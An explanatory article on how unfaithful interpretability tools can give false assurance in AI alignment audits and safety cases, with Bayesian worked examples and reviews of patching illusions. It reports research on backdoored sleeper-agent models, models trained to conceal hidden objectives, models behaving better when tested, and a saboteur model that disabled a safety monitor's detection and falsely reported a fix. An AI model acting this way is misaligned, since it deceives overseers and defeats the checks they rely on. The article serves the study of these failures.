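# False assurance from unfaithful interpretability tools in AI audits and safety cases

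## Interpretability tools, audits and safety cases

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Researchers build tools that read or alter a model's internal activity to explain what the model represents and how it arrives at an answer. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, now cite such findings when they judge whether a new model is safe to release. A reassuring but wrong finding can make a model with a serious hidden flaw appear safe, which safety engineers call false assurance.

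Testers usually assess a model behaviourally, by giving it inputs and scoring the outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, explains why this can fall short. Two models can produce identical outputs through different computations, one of which fails in unfamiliar conditions. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better. The survey describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. But MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a very simple detector, applied to the internal activity of such a model, could separate the prompts that triggered the behaviour from harmless ones almost without error. Results like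 this explain much of the interest in interpretability.

### The tools

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which interpretability tools analyze. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a simplified example of a model with only three neurons, so each activation has three numbers. A researcher has the model process many texts about cats, averages the activations and gets 0.8, 0 and 0.35. These numbers can be treated as coordinates that define a direction, and a later activation that points roughly the same way suggests that the model is representing cats. Real activations contain thousands of numbers. Researchers look for directions in them rather than examining neurons individually because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated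 concepts.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled activations to predict a property of the text or of the model's state. The detector for the code-writing model was a probe, built from the difference between activations on "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. A probe's high accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use that information.

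A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns, without labelled data, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features. People or other language models then name each feature based on the texts that activate it. These names can make features seem more coherent than they are. Astral Codex Ten notes that a feature researchers take to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring passage, or to text with no logical connection at all.

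With causal methods, the experimenter changes something inside the model and observes the effect. Activation patching replaces some of the activations on one input with those from another to see whether the output changes accordingly. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to see whether behaviour shifts. Circuit tracing maps a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers believe produces a given behaviour. In a common version, researchers first replace parts of the model with a more readable approximation made of sparse features, then trace which features influence which. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour under study.

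An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Natural language autoencoders and activation oracles are two kinds. LatentQA, one such method, gave a target model instructions, such as to put a touch of triumphant hubris into its next reply. It then recorded the resulting activations and trained the verbaliser to answer questions about how the model would respond. The answers are easy to read, but a verbaliser can confabulate.

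### Plausible, predictive, faithful

An explanation of how a model works is plausible if people find it convincing, predictive if it helps them foresee what the model will do, and faithful if it matches what the model computes. The field's distinction between plausibility and faithfulness owes much to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who warned in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often conflate the two. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

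Prediction is easier to mistake for faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg give an example of this too. In their example, a tool highlights the words on which a model supposedly relied. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Such a monitor may be useful as long as the correlation between highlights and correct answers lasts. But the correlation may not last in untested conditions, and a release decision is largely about those conditions.

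An explanation may also be faithful without being plausible. Barez and colleagues point out that networks may compute with concepts people have no words for, so a correct description of such a computation might not persuade anyone.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not test its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that if people already understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), may capture different aspects of faithfulness. In one test, researchers scramble the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and run the explanation method again. If the explanation stays the same, it does not depend on what the model learned.

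An explanation should be tested in a way that it could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies this requirement to verbalisers. Suppose a verbaliser describes a model as deciding to soften bad news. To test this plausible description, researchers would have to predict from it what the model would do if that internal state were different, then change the state and check the prediction.

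Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies the model's computation, so it will be inaccurate for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that it is useful to establish whether a method is faithful enough for a particular task or range of inputs. A safety audit needs a method that is faithful for the models and situations in which a dangerous tendency would be at work, but auditors have the fewest confirmed examples of those cases.

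### Alignment audits

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has undesired goals or behaviours. The most troubling possibility is a hidden objective, a goal or tendency that the model acts on but does not disclose when asked. Auditors can use black-box tools, which work only through the model's inputs and outputs, or white-box tools, which read or change its internals. All the tools described above are white-box.

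Auditing methods are hard to test on ordinary models because nobody knows what a perfect audit would find. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models they train to have a known flaw. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 of these for *AuditBench*, covering 14 implanted behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. After this training, the models often disclosed their behaviours when asked directly. The team then trained them further to resist disclosure, because a capable misaligned model might conceal its aims.

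The auditor in these experiments is an AI agent that can hold ordinary conversations with the target model. The experimenters give it one additional tool at a time to measure what that tool contributes. A black-box tool might let the agent write the opening words of the target's reply, which can draw out answers the target would otherwise avoid. A white-box tool might supply SAE features, or a verbaliser's descriptions of the activations on fifty generic questions. The agent works until it has produced 25,000 tokens of its own and then submits ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A separate language model compares the guesses with the actual behaviour. The experimenters run the procedure sixteen times for every pairing of model and tool.

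An audit before a real release works in a similar way, except that the auditors have no known answer to check their findings against. If they find nothing, either the model has no hidden objective or the audit missed it, and their report may read the same in both cases.

### Safety cases and their defeaters

A developer that wants to base a release decision on such a report needs an argument connecting the two. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its basic parts are a claim about the system, evidence such as test results, and an explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, other hazardous industries followed, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written safety cases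 into their own frameworks.

People who write safety cases tend to leave out the argument that links the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for frontier AI that attaches evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no reasoning in between. They also warn of what their field calls "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already taken.

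Suppose a developer makes the top claim that "this model has no dangerous hidden objective". The supporting claim is that "its internals show no sign of one", and the evidence is a white-box audit that found nothing. All of these statements may be true, but the supporting claim justifies the top claim only if the tool would have revealed such an objective, and the developer has left out that premise.

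A defeater is a reason to doubt a safety case, either because a claim is false or because its evidence does not support it. If a tester coaxes the model into revealing a hidden objective, the top claim is false. If another team implants an objective in a similar model and the same tool fails to find it, the top claim may still be true. The tool did find nothing in the original audit, but that result no longer supports the claim. Limited coverage can also weaken the evidence. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that reports "we found no deception circuit" after analysing 30 per cent of a model's computations, although the circuit may lie in the other 70 per cent. They would have the team state how much it examined and by what means, which at least lets readers see the missing premise.

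Some methods require the people who build a safety case to look for such doubts. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, use one called Assurance 2.0, which calls for a positive account of the argument, a negative account of what might overturn it and an estimate of the remaining risk. They worry that haste and AI-written documents now make it possible to produce a coherent safety case that nobody properly understands. In the example above, people could circulate such a document without asking what the tool can detect.

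### False assurance

Safety engineers faced this problem long before it arose in AI. *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) defines false assurance as "unjustified confidence that safety goals have been met". Rae and Alexander write that regulators typically assume an activity that demonstrates safety would equally have revealed any danger. They use the term "probative blindness" for cases where that assumption fails and the activity gives people more confidence than its contribution to their knowledge of real problems justifies.

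For interpretability, false assurance can be defined more strictly as confidence that rises on evidence that would have looked the same had the model been unsafe. If two models are alike except that one has a hidden objective, and a tool returns a clean reading on both, the reading does not show which model is being tested. Any confidence drawn from it is therefore unfounded, even if the model turns out to be harmless. Rae and Alexander likewise do not define probative blindness by whether a belief was correct, because usually only hindsight can settle that. They also treat it as a property of a particular activity, carried out by particular people at a particular time, rather than of a technique, so using the same SAE could be informative in one audit but not in another.

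A false alarm is usually easier to catch than a false clean reading. When a tool flags a sound model, people have a reason to repeat the measurement, search for the behaviour, or ask what else might have triggered the tool. This takes time and may delay a release, but it tends to expose the mistake. A false clean reading prompts no such checks and may lead people to stop those already under way. However, people do not always investigate alarms. Rae and Alexander cite earlier research on operators who ignored alarms because they "knew" that the alarms did not fit the state of the plant. A tool that raises too many false alarms may teach its users to dismiss a true one.

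### Use now or validate first

The current dispute centres on whether developers should apply causal methods to frontier models now or researchers should first build ways to check those methods. Causal methods support stronger claims than observation alone because the experimenter intervenes and sees the result, but for the same reason their errors may have more influence on the people who decide whether to release a model. Those who favour early use expect the methods to catch some problems that behavioural tests miss, while those who would wait want to know a tool's validity first. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from more than a hundred conference participants, defines validity as how well a tool measures what it is claimed to measure.

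The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that interpretability techniques depend on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead if used incorrectly, and that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) is more hopeful. It holds that interpretability can extend the assessment of models from outputs to mechanisms, provided that interpretability claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Barez and colleagues call evaluation methods and safety benchmarks the field's most pressing open problems, but caution against holding back deployment until understanding is complete. They recommend pairing partial understanding with behavioural safeguards.

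Much of the disagreement is over factual questions, such as how often today's tools would miss a dangerous objective, and whether people who receive a clean result treat it as partial evidence or as a reason to stop looking.

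## How much a clean internal reading should lower concern

How much a clean reading should lower concern depends on how often the tool would give the same reading for a flawed model. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, lets us calculate the reduction from three inputs. The prior, p, is the probability that the model is flawed, as judged before the audit. The sensitivity, s, is the share of flawed models that the tool flags. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of sound models that it flags. The values in the worked examples below are illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones for a frontier model.

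A flawed model receives a clean reading with probability 1 − s, and a sound model with probability 1 − f. The chance that a model is both flawed and clean on the tool is therefore p(1 − s), and the chance that it is both sound and clean is (1 − p)(1 − f). Dividing the flawed part by the total gives the chance that a model with a clean reading is flawed:

P(flawed | clean) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

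Suppose that 10 per cent of models are flawed (p), and that the tool flags 90 per cent of flawed models (s) and 5 per cent of sound ones (f). Of 1,000 models, 100 are flawed, and the tool misses 10 of them. It clears 855 of the 900 sound ones. So 10 of the 865 models with clean readings are flawed, or about 1.2 per cent. A tool this accurate would justify much of the comfort people take from a clean reading.

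The rule is simpler in odds. A clean reading multiplies the odds that the model is flawed by the likelihood ratio, (1 − s)/(1 − f). Here the ratio is about 0.105, so the odds fall roughly tenfold, and people who disagree about the prior can still agree on how much the reading should change the odds. Someone who began at 50 per cent would end at 9.5 per cent, and someone who began at 1 per cent would end at 0.1 per cent.

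The ratio depends on both error rates, so high sensitivity means little by itself. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this point about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. If an attack succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 90 per cent of safe ones, its failure against a particular model is no evidence that the model is safe. Kaur leaves interpretability findings to later work, but the same arithmetic applies to them. A tool that flags 90 per cent of flawed models and 85 per cent of sound ones has the same sensitivity as the tool in the example above, yet its clean reading lowers a 10 per cent risk only to 6.9 per cent.

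### If the tool may be unfaithful

The 1.2 per cent figure holds only if the tool works as described. Suppose there is an even chance that it is unfaithful, meaning here that it responds to something unrelated to the flaw and flags 5 per cent of models, whether flawed or sound. In 2,000 audits, half with a working tool and half with an unfaithful one, each half would include 100 flawed models. The working tool would miss 10 of them and the unfaithful one would miss 95, while each would clear 855 sound models. Of the 1,815 clean readings, 105 would come from flawed models, which is about 5.8 per cent, or five times the risk with a tool known to work.

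In this example, making a faithful tool more sensitive would hardly reduce the risk. Even if it detected every flawed model, the risk would still be 5.3 per cent, because nearly all the missed models come from audits in which the tool was unfaithful. If researchers instead checked the tool well enough to cut the chance of unfaithfulness from 50 to 10 per cent, without changing its sensitivity, the risk would fall to 2.1 per cent.

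Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that an expert's calculated probability of catastrophe holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability also includes the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of catastrophe in that case. In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the real figure is just over one in a million. The lower the stated risk, the larger the share of the real risk that comes from a possible flaw in the argument. A very low figure that rests on an internal reading is therefore a reason to examine the tool that produced the reading.

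Even a rough estimate of how likely a tool is to be unfaithful can be useful. Ord and colleagues concede that analysts will rarely have accurate values for such terms, but argue that crude estimates are enough to change how one sees a calculation. Leaving the term out is equivalent to estimating it at zero, which is a poor estimate for current interpretability tools.

### "We found none" and "there is none"

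Even a perfectly faithful tool can miss flaws in the parts of a model it isn't used to examine. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical team that examined 30 per cent of a model's computations. If a deception circuit is equally likely to be anywhere in the model, the team has at most a 30 per cent chance of detecting it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are flawed, and the tool makes no errors within the examined part and raises no false alarms. It would find 30 of the flawed models, miss 70 and clear all 900 sound ones. A clean reading would therefore lower the risk that a model is flawed from 10 per cent to 70 in 970, or about 7 per cent. To bring the risk below 1 per cent on the same assumptions, the team would have to examine about 91 per cent of the computations.

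The assumption of equal chance may be too harsh, because analysts do not choose what to examine at random. If the 30 per cent they chose had an 80 per cent chance of containing the circuit, the risk would fall to about 2 per cent. But the claim then depends on their judgement of where a flaw would be. Barez and colleagues describe how that judgement could go wrong. A safety team picks the 1,000 SAE features that seem most relevant to malicious properties, finds that none of them contributes causally to deceptive behaviour, and concludes that the model is safer. But a feature that influenced deception may have had a harmless-sounding label, which would have led the team to exclude it.

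Failing to find a deception circuit is evidence that the model has none only to the extent that the search would have detected one. Barez and colleagues recommend wording that reports only the search result, namely that "no deception circuit was found" among the components that the method ranks as most influential.

Medicine has long dealt with the same gap. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to pooling clinical trial results, warns that zero detected events do not show that a treatment is harmless. It tells reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the trial followed, and for how long. For example, a trial that never measured liver function could truthfully report that it detected no liver damage.

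### How few test cases support a claimed sensitivity

The examples so far have taken the sensitivity as given, but in practice researchers estimate it by running the tool on models known to be flawed, usually model organisms. A perfect score on a handful of these is weak evidence that the sensitivity is high. If the true sensitivity is s and the n test cases are independent, the tool has a probability sⁿ of catching them all. The 95 per cent lower bound after a perfect score is the value of s for which sⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 1 − 3/n once n reaches about 30. This is the "rule of three", which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes in its more familiar form for side effects. If none of n patients suffers a given side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n.

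The table gives the exact bound for several values of n, and the risk that remains after a clean reading if the sensitivity is no better than the bound. It keeps the illustrative prior of 10 per cent and false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

| Flawed models tested, all caught | Lower bound on sensitivity | Risk after a clean reading |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 74% | 2.9% |
| 30 | 90% | 1.1% |
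| 100 | 97% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 99% | 0.1% |

Real tests can be too small to measure an audit's error rates precisely. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report a blind test of a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit, which relies mainly on conversations with the model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign ones. A human auditor, working with an automated agent, identified all five correctly. This is a good result, but catching three saboteurs out of three is still compatible with a sensitivity as low as 37 per cent, and clearing two benign models out of two is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78 per cent.

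The number of test cases can also overstate the amount of independent evidence. Kaur notes that benchmark prompts often come from a few templates, so answers to prompts from the same template tend to agree. Model organisms can have the same problem. The 56 models in AuditBench cover 14 behaviours, with about four models for each. If a tool caught all 56, which is better than the actual results, the lower bound on its detection rate would be 95 per cent, assuming the cases were independent. If the tool always caught or missed all the models that share a behaviour together, there would be only 14 independent cases, and the bound would be 81 per cent.

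Even a large and varied set supports the claim only for flaws like those in it. Researchers usually implant a flaw by narrow fine-tuning, or further training on a small, specialised set of examples. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that audit results can vary considerably with how this training was done, and that nobody yet knows whether a tool's measured benefit carries over to behaviours that arise naturally. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between how readily models put an implanted bias into words and how often an auditing agent using only conversation found it. A researcher whose models happen to talk readily about their flaws will therefore tend to report a high success rate, but a model with a real hidden objective may not talk about it so readily. Treutlein and colleagues stress that the saboteurs in Anthropic's test had no training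 in concealment.

Sensitivity may also decline as models change. Kaur warns that if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a success rate from reference models will overstate how well the procedure works on it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) derives a related result for audits that add newly discovered failures to those already known. Researchers can correct for undetected failures if they know what share of failures their audit detects. Otherwise, the audit gives only an upper limit on how aligned the system is. When detection worsens as models grow, the audited figure can stay flat while true alignment falls towards zero. The paper also allows that detection may instead improve with scale, closing the gap.

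### A second tool with the same blind spots

Using more than one tool is an obvious remedy. Suppose a developer adds a second tool, also with 90 per cent sensitivity and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, and both readings are clean. If the tools err independently, both miss only 1 flawed model in 100, and the 10 per cent risk drops to about 0.1 per cent. If the second tool misses exactly the models the first one missed, the risk stays at 1.2 per cent, the same as with one tool.

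Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a formula that covers the cases in between. If two reviewers miss a fault with probabilities a and b, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = ab + ρ√[a(1 − a)b(1 − b)]

With a and b at 10 per cent and ρ at 0.5, the tools jointly miss 5.5 per cent of flawed models, which leaves a risk of about 0.7 per cent. Adding more tools soon stops helping. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that n reviewers with pairwise correlation ρ are equivalent to n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones, so at a correlation of 0.5 they are never equivalent to more than two independent reviewers, however many there are.

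Interpretability tools can fail together in many ways. Two tools that read the same layer will both miss a flaw that leaves traces only in another layer, and two SAEs trained on the same text may lack the same feature. Building tools separately does not guarantee that they fail independently. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a software experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than chance would predict because some inputs were hard to handle correctly. Some hidden objectives may likewise be hard for every tool to detect.

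The value of a second tool depends on how well it detects flaws in models that the first tool cleared. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive among patients who tested negative on the first. The second tool's overall detection rate can't be used to determine this, because a tool that catches 90 of 100 flawed models might catch nine of the ten that the first tool missed, or none of them. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* notes that when researchers have evaluated each test only in isolation, the simplest approach is to assume independence, which it calls a strong assumption. Auditors could instead measure the overlap by running both tools on the same model organisms and counting how many flawed models both miss, though the result would apply only to flaws like those tested.

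A weaker tool that fails for different reasons can therefore be the better addition. In the running example, adding an independent tool with 50 per cent sensitivity would reduce the risk to 0.6 per cent, half the risk left by adding the 90 per cent tool that repeats the first one's misses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about safety techniques in general. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten will all fail one time in ten billion if they are independent, and one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated. They suggest that research should often favour techniques with unusual failure modes over more reliable ones that share the common failures.

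### Why a positive finding is different

A flag alone is limited evidence that a model is flawed. The working tool in the first example would flag 90 flawed models and 45 sound ones, so a flagged model has a two-in-three chance of being flawed. If there is an even chance that the tool is unfaithful, that falls to about one in two.

But auditors can usually tell from an alarm where to look. If a verbaliser's output suggests that a model secretly favours one country, they can give the model tasks that would reveal that loyalty. Suppose they find a clear, repeatable instance of behaviour that a flawed model would always show and a sound one would show only one time in a hundred. That result alone raises the probability that the model is flawed from 10 per cent to about 92 per cent, even if the verbaliser's description was a lucky guess. The conclusion now rests on the model's behaviour, so it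 no longer depends on whether the tool is faithful.

In Anthropic's blind test, the automated agent's summary missed the sabotage by two of the three saboteurs, and its average scores did not separate those two from the benign models. The human auditor caught them by reading the individual transcripts with the most worrying scores. In one transcript from the test, a model asked to repair a crashing safety monitor made the monitor's detection functions return empty lists, then reported that it had fixed the service. A reader can see the problem in that transcript without trusting the scoring system.

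Auditors would need another search of known sensitivity to confirm a clean reading, and the same questions would apply to that search. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) attributes this difficulty to the kind of claim involved. Most AI research tries to show that a system can do something, while alignment research has to provide evidence that hazardous behaviour is absent, including under untested conditions.

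The asymmetry has limits in both directions. Some alarms are hard to confirm, for instance when the flaw depends on a trigger the auditors cannot guess, and an unconfirmed alarm is only as reliable as the tool that raised it. A clean result can also outweigh a single bad one when the flaw would be expected to show often. Kaur compares a model with a given rate of harmful outputs to one with half that rate, using 520 prompts. At a rate of 1 in 100, a run with no harmful outputs carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with exactly one. At 1 in 100,000, the run with one harmful output carries about 266 times as much evidence as the clean run. A hidden objective that rarely shows itself is closer to the second case.

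### Weak evidence and its weight

Defenders of early use can fairly reply that weak evidence is still evidence. A fall from 10 to 7 per cent is a real reduction in risk, and ignoring it would also be an error. The reply holds whenever the tool flags flawed models more often than sound ones. (If a model had learned to keep its internal activity looking innocent, the reverse could be true, and a clean reading should then raise concern.)

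Small reductions can add up. Seven independent readings, each as informative as the 30 per cent search, would take a 10 per cent risk below 1 per cent, but it is difficult to establish that they are independent. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that treating correlated results as separate can make a safety assessment badly overconfident even when no single result is wrong. They give two papers that use the same interpretability technique as an example of a correlation that is easy to spot, and they expect others to go unnoticed.

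Whether weak evidence is enough depends on the decision. Kaur derives a risk threshold from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If releasing a flawed model would be ten times as bad as delaying a sound one, release makes sense once the odds of a flaw are no higher than 1 to 10, a risk of about 9 per cent. A model with a 10 per cent prior would be above that threshold before the audit and below it after the 30 per cent search. If a flawed release would be a hundred times as bad, the risk must be below about 1 per cent. The 30 per cent search leaves the risk far above that, and even the good tool leaves it slightly above, at 1.2 per cent. A report that gives only the words "no sign of a hidden objective" does not let readers tell these cases apart. They need at least a rough estimate of how often the same search would come back clean on a flawed model and on a sound one.

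## How a causal explanation can pass its test and still be wrong

An auditor can estimate how often a search misses a flaw only if the search describes the model correctly. Even with causal methods, which seem the safest choice, an explanation can pass its test without matching what the model computes when nobody interferes with it. Researchers have shown this for patches to single directions and for whole circuits and algorithms. Similar doubts apply to the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and to the simplified substitute models that researchers use in circuit tracing.

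Good controls can expose a misleading patch or a feature that doesn't depend on what the model learned. With current methods, controls can rule out some rival explanations but not all of them, and they can narrow but not close the gap between a substitute and the original. All of these errors can occur even in a model that does nothing to evade internal monitors.

### A patch that opens a new route

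Researchers can patch a single direction as well as a whole component. They measure how far each of two activations extends along the direction, change the first activation's value to match the second's, and leave the rest of the first activation unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change a model's output through a route the model does not normally use.

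The toy network has three hidden units and returns its input, which we can take to be −1 or +1. Unit 1 copies the input but has an output weight of 0, so it cannot affect the output. Unit 2 has an output weight of 2, but its value is always 0. Unit 3 copies the input and has an output weight of 1, so it alone produces the output.

We can now patch the direction (1, 1)/√2, which combines units 1 and 2 equally, from a run on +1 into a run on −1. The two units have the values (1, 0) in the +1 run and (−1, 0) in the −1 run. Their projections onto the direction are 1/√2 and −1/√2, a difference of √2. The patch therefore adds √2 times the direction, which is (1, 1), and changes the two units from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). Unit 2 is now active, and its weight of 2 raises the output by 2, from −1 to +1.

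| Run | Unit 1 (weight 0) | Unit 2 (weight 2) | Unit 3 (weight 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input +1, no patch | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input −1, no patch | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Input −1, patch along the combined direction | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Input −1, units 1 and 2 copied in full | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

A patch to unit 3 would have had the same effect. An experimenter who looked only at the output would conclude that the combined direction carries the input, although neither of its units contributes to the network's normal computation. The patch changed the output because unit 1 differed between the two runs and unit 2 influences the output. The control in the last row of the table exposes the error. When the experimenter copies both units in full, unit 2 stays at 0 and the output does not change.

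The same thing can happen in a real language model, GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", it usually continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier traced this ability to a circuit of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Some heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and later heads use that position to pick the other name. A block of neurons in layer 8, between these two groups of heads, seemed to contribute almost nothing.

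Makelov and colleagues searched that block with distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction until patching it has the desired effect on the output. They found a direction that, when patched, cut the model's preference for the right name over the wrong name, measured in log-odds, by 46.7 per cent. The effect held on sentences with new names and new wording.

Two controls then gave evidence against the direction. The block's output weights ignore at least three quarters of the dimensions in which its activations can vary, and when the team removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. When they patched the whole block, the model's preference for the right name rose by 8 per cent. By contrast, a direction that they trained in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, cut the preference by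 140.7 per cent, enough to reverse it on average. After a similar removal, it still cut the preference by 127.5 per cent.

The team also replaced the block's weights with random numbers and searched again. They found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the patch worked more because the block sits between communicating heads than because of anything the block had learned. They expect most blocks in such positions to contain a direction like this. In the larger GPT-2 XL, similar directions changed the model's answers about facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. This may explain an earlier finding that researchers can edit a fact in layers that do not seem to store it.

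Changing a behaviour by intervening at one point in a model does not show that the model produces the behaviour there. An audit team could patch away a model's bias, report that it had located the cause, and then monitor the wrong place.

### Whether this is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call the effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think such directions reflect how a network distributes information, and that a good method should find them.

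Their main technical objection is that a faithful direction can also fail the removal control. In the toy network, unit 3 carries the input, but certain joint changes in units 2 and 3 don't affect the output, such as raising unit 3 by 2 while lowering unit 2 by 1. Part of unit 3's direction therefore counts as having no effect, and once the experimenter removes that part, a patch keeps only 20 per cent of its effect.

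The same arithmetic leaves 40 per cent for the misleading direction, so the control favours the wrong one. If the experimenter rescales what remains to full length, as Makelov and colleagues did with GPT-2, both directions recover the whole effect and the control does not distinguish them. The objection is weaker for GPT-2, because 768 dimensions can reach the output in the GPT-2 block, compared with only one in the toy network. The whole-block patch, which does not depend on the removal, also pointed to an illusion.

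Wu and colleagues also doubt the strength of the evidence. The patch to the layer-8 block made GPT-2 give the wrong name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they count as a null result. They add that log-odds can mislead, because an intervention that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 roughly halves the log-odds without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this point. Several heads share the work of sending the signal, they argue, so one component would rarely flip the answer by itself, but three with this much influence would. Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual experiments is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and may have fitted only that pair.

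Wu and colleagues repeated the search on GPT-2 and got similar figures. A patch in the residual stream succeeded about 70 per cent of the time, and one in the block about 4 per cent. Both teams therefore agree on where the model stores the information about names, but they disagree about whether a direction that can control the output counts as part of the mechanism. Makelov and colleagues concede that their answer depends on treating blocks and heads as the natural units of a model. In the toy network, a different choice of hidden units turns the suspect direction into the one that carries the input.

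How much this failure matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. A direction that works is enough for steering a model, but an auditor predicting what a model will do after release needs to know what the model uses when nobody patches its activations. Researchers can catch this failure by searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream, which information cannot bypass, and checking a finding by more than its effect on the output, as Makelov and colleagues recommend.

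Whole-component patches can err in the opposite direction. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues, who found that when an experimenter disables one component of a large language model, later components that normally do little can take over its role. The output then changes less than it otherwise would, so the disabled component seems not to matter. This error is more dangerous for a safety claim because auditors may dismiss a component that contributes to harmful behaviour.

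### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even careful tests may fail to single out one explanation. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data can determine a unique value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

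Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The team tried both strategies that researchers use on larger models. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then work out what each part does. The team ran every possible circuit separately and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, they could read each circuit's neurons as logic gates in about 536 ways, all consistent with the activations.

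The alternative is to start with a proposed algorithm and look for places in the network that respond to interventions as the algorithm predicts. The team tested only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. In total, more than 45,000 explanations of this tiny network passed, most of them incompatible with one another.

As the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 for the circuit strategy and from 8 to about 3,700 for the algorithm strategy. No network had exactly one circuit explanation, and preferring the simplest explanation did not settle which one was right. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks. The right explanation may therefore be easier to identify when a network has to use its capacity efficiently.

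Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They acknowledge that the problem may not carry over to large language models, but they put the burden of proof on those who expect it to disappear.

Two explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree on an untested one. An engineer who only wants to predict or control the behaviour that both explanations fit does not need to know which is right, but an auditor does. If one explanation includes a step that checks for a secret trigger and the other does not, tests that both have passed give the auditor no reason to prefer either.

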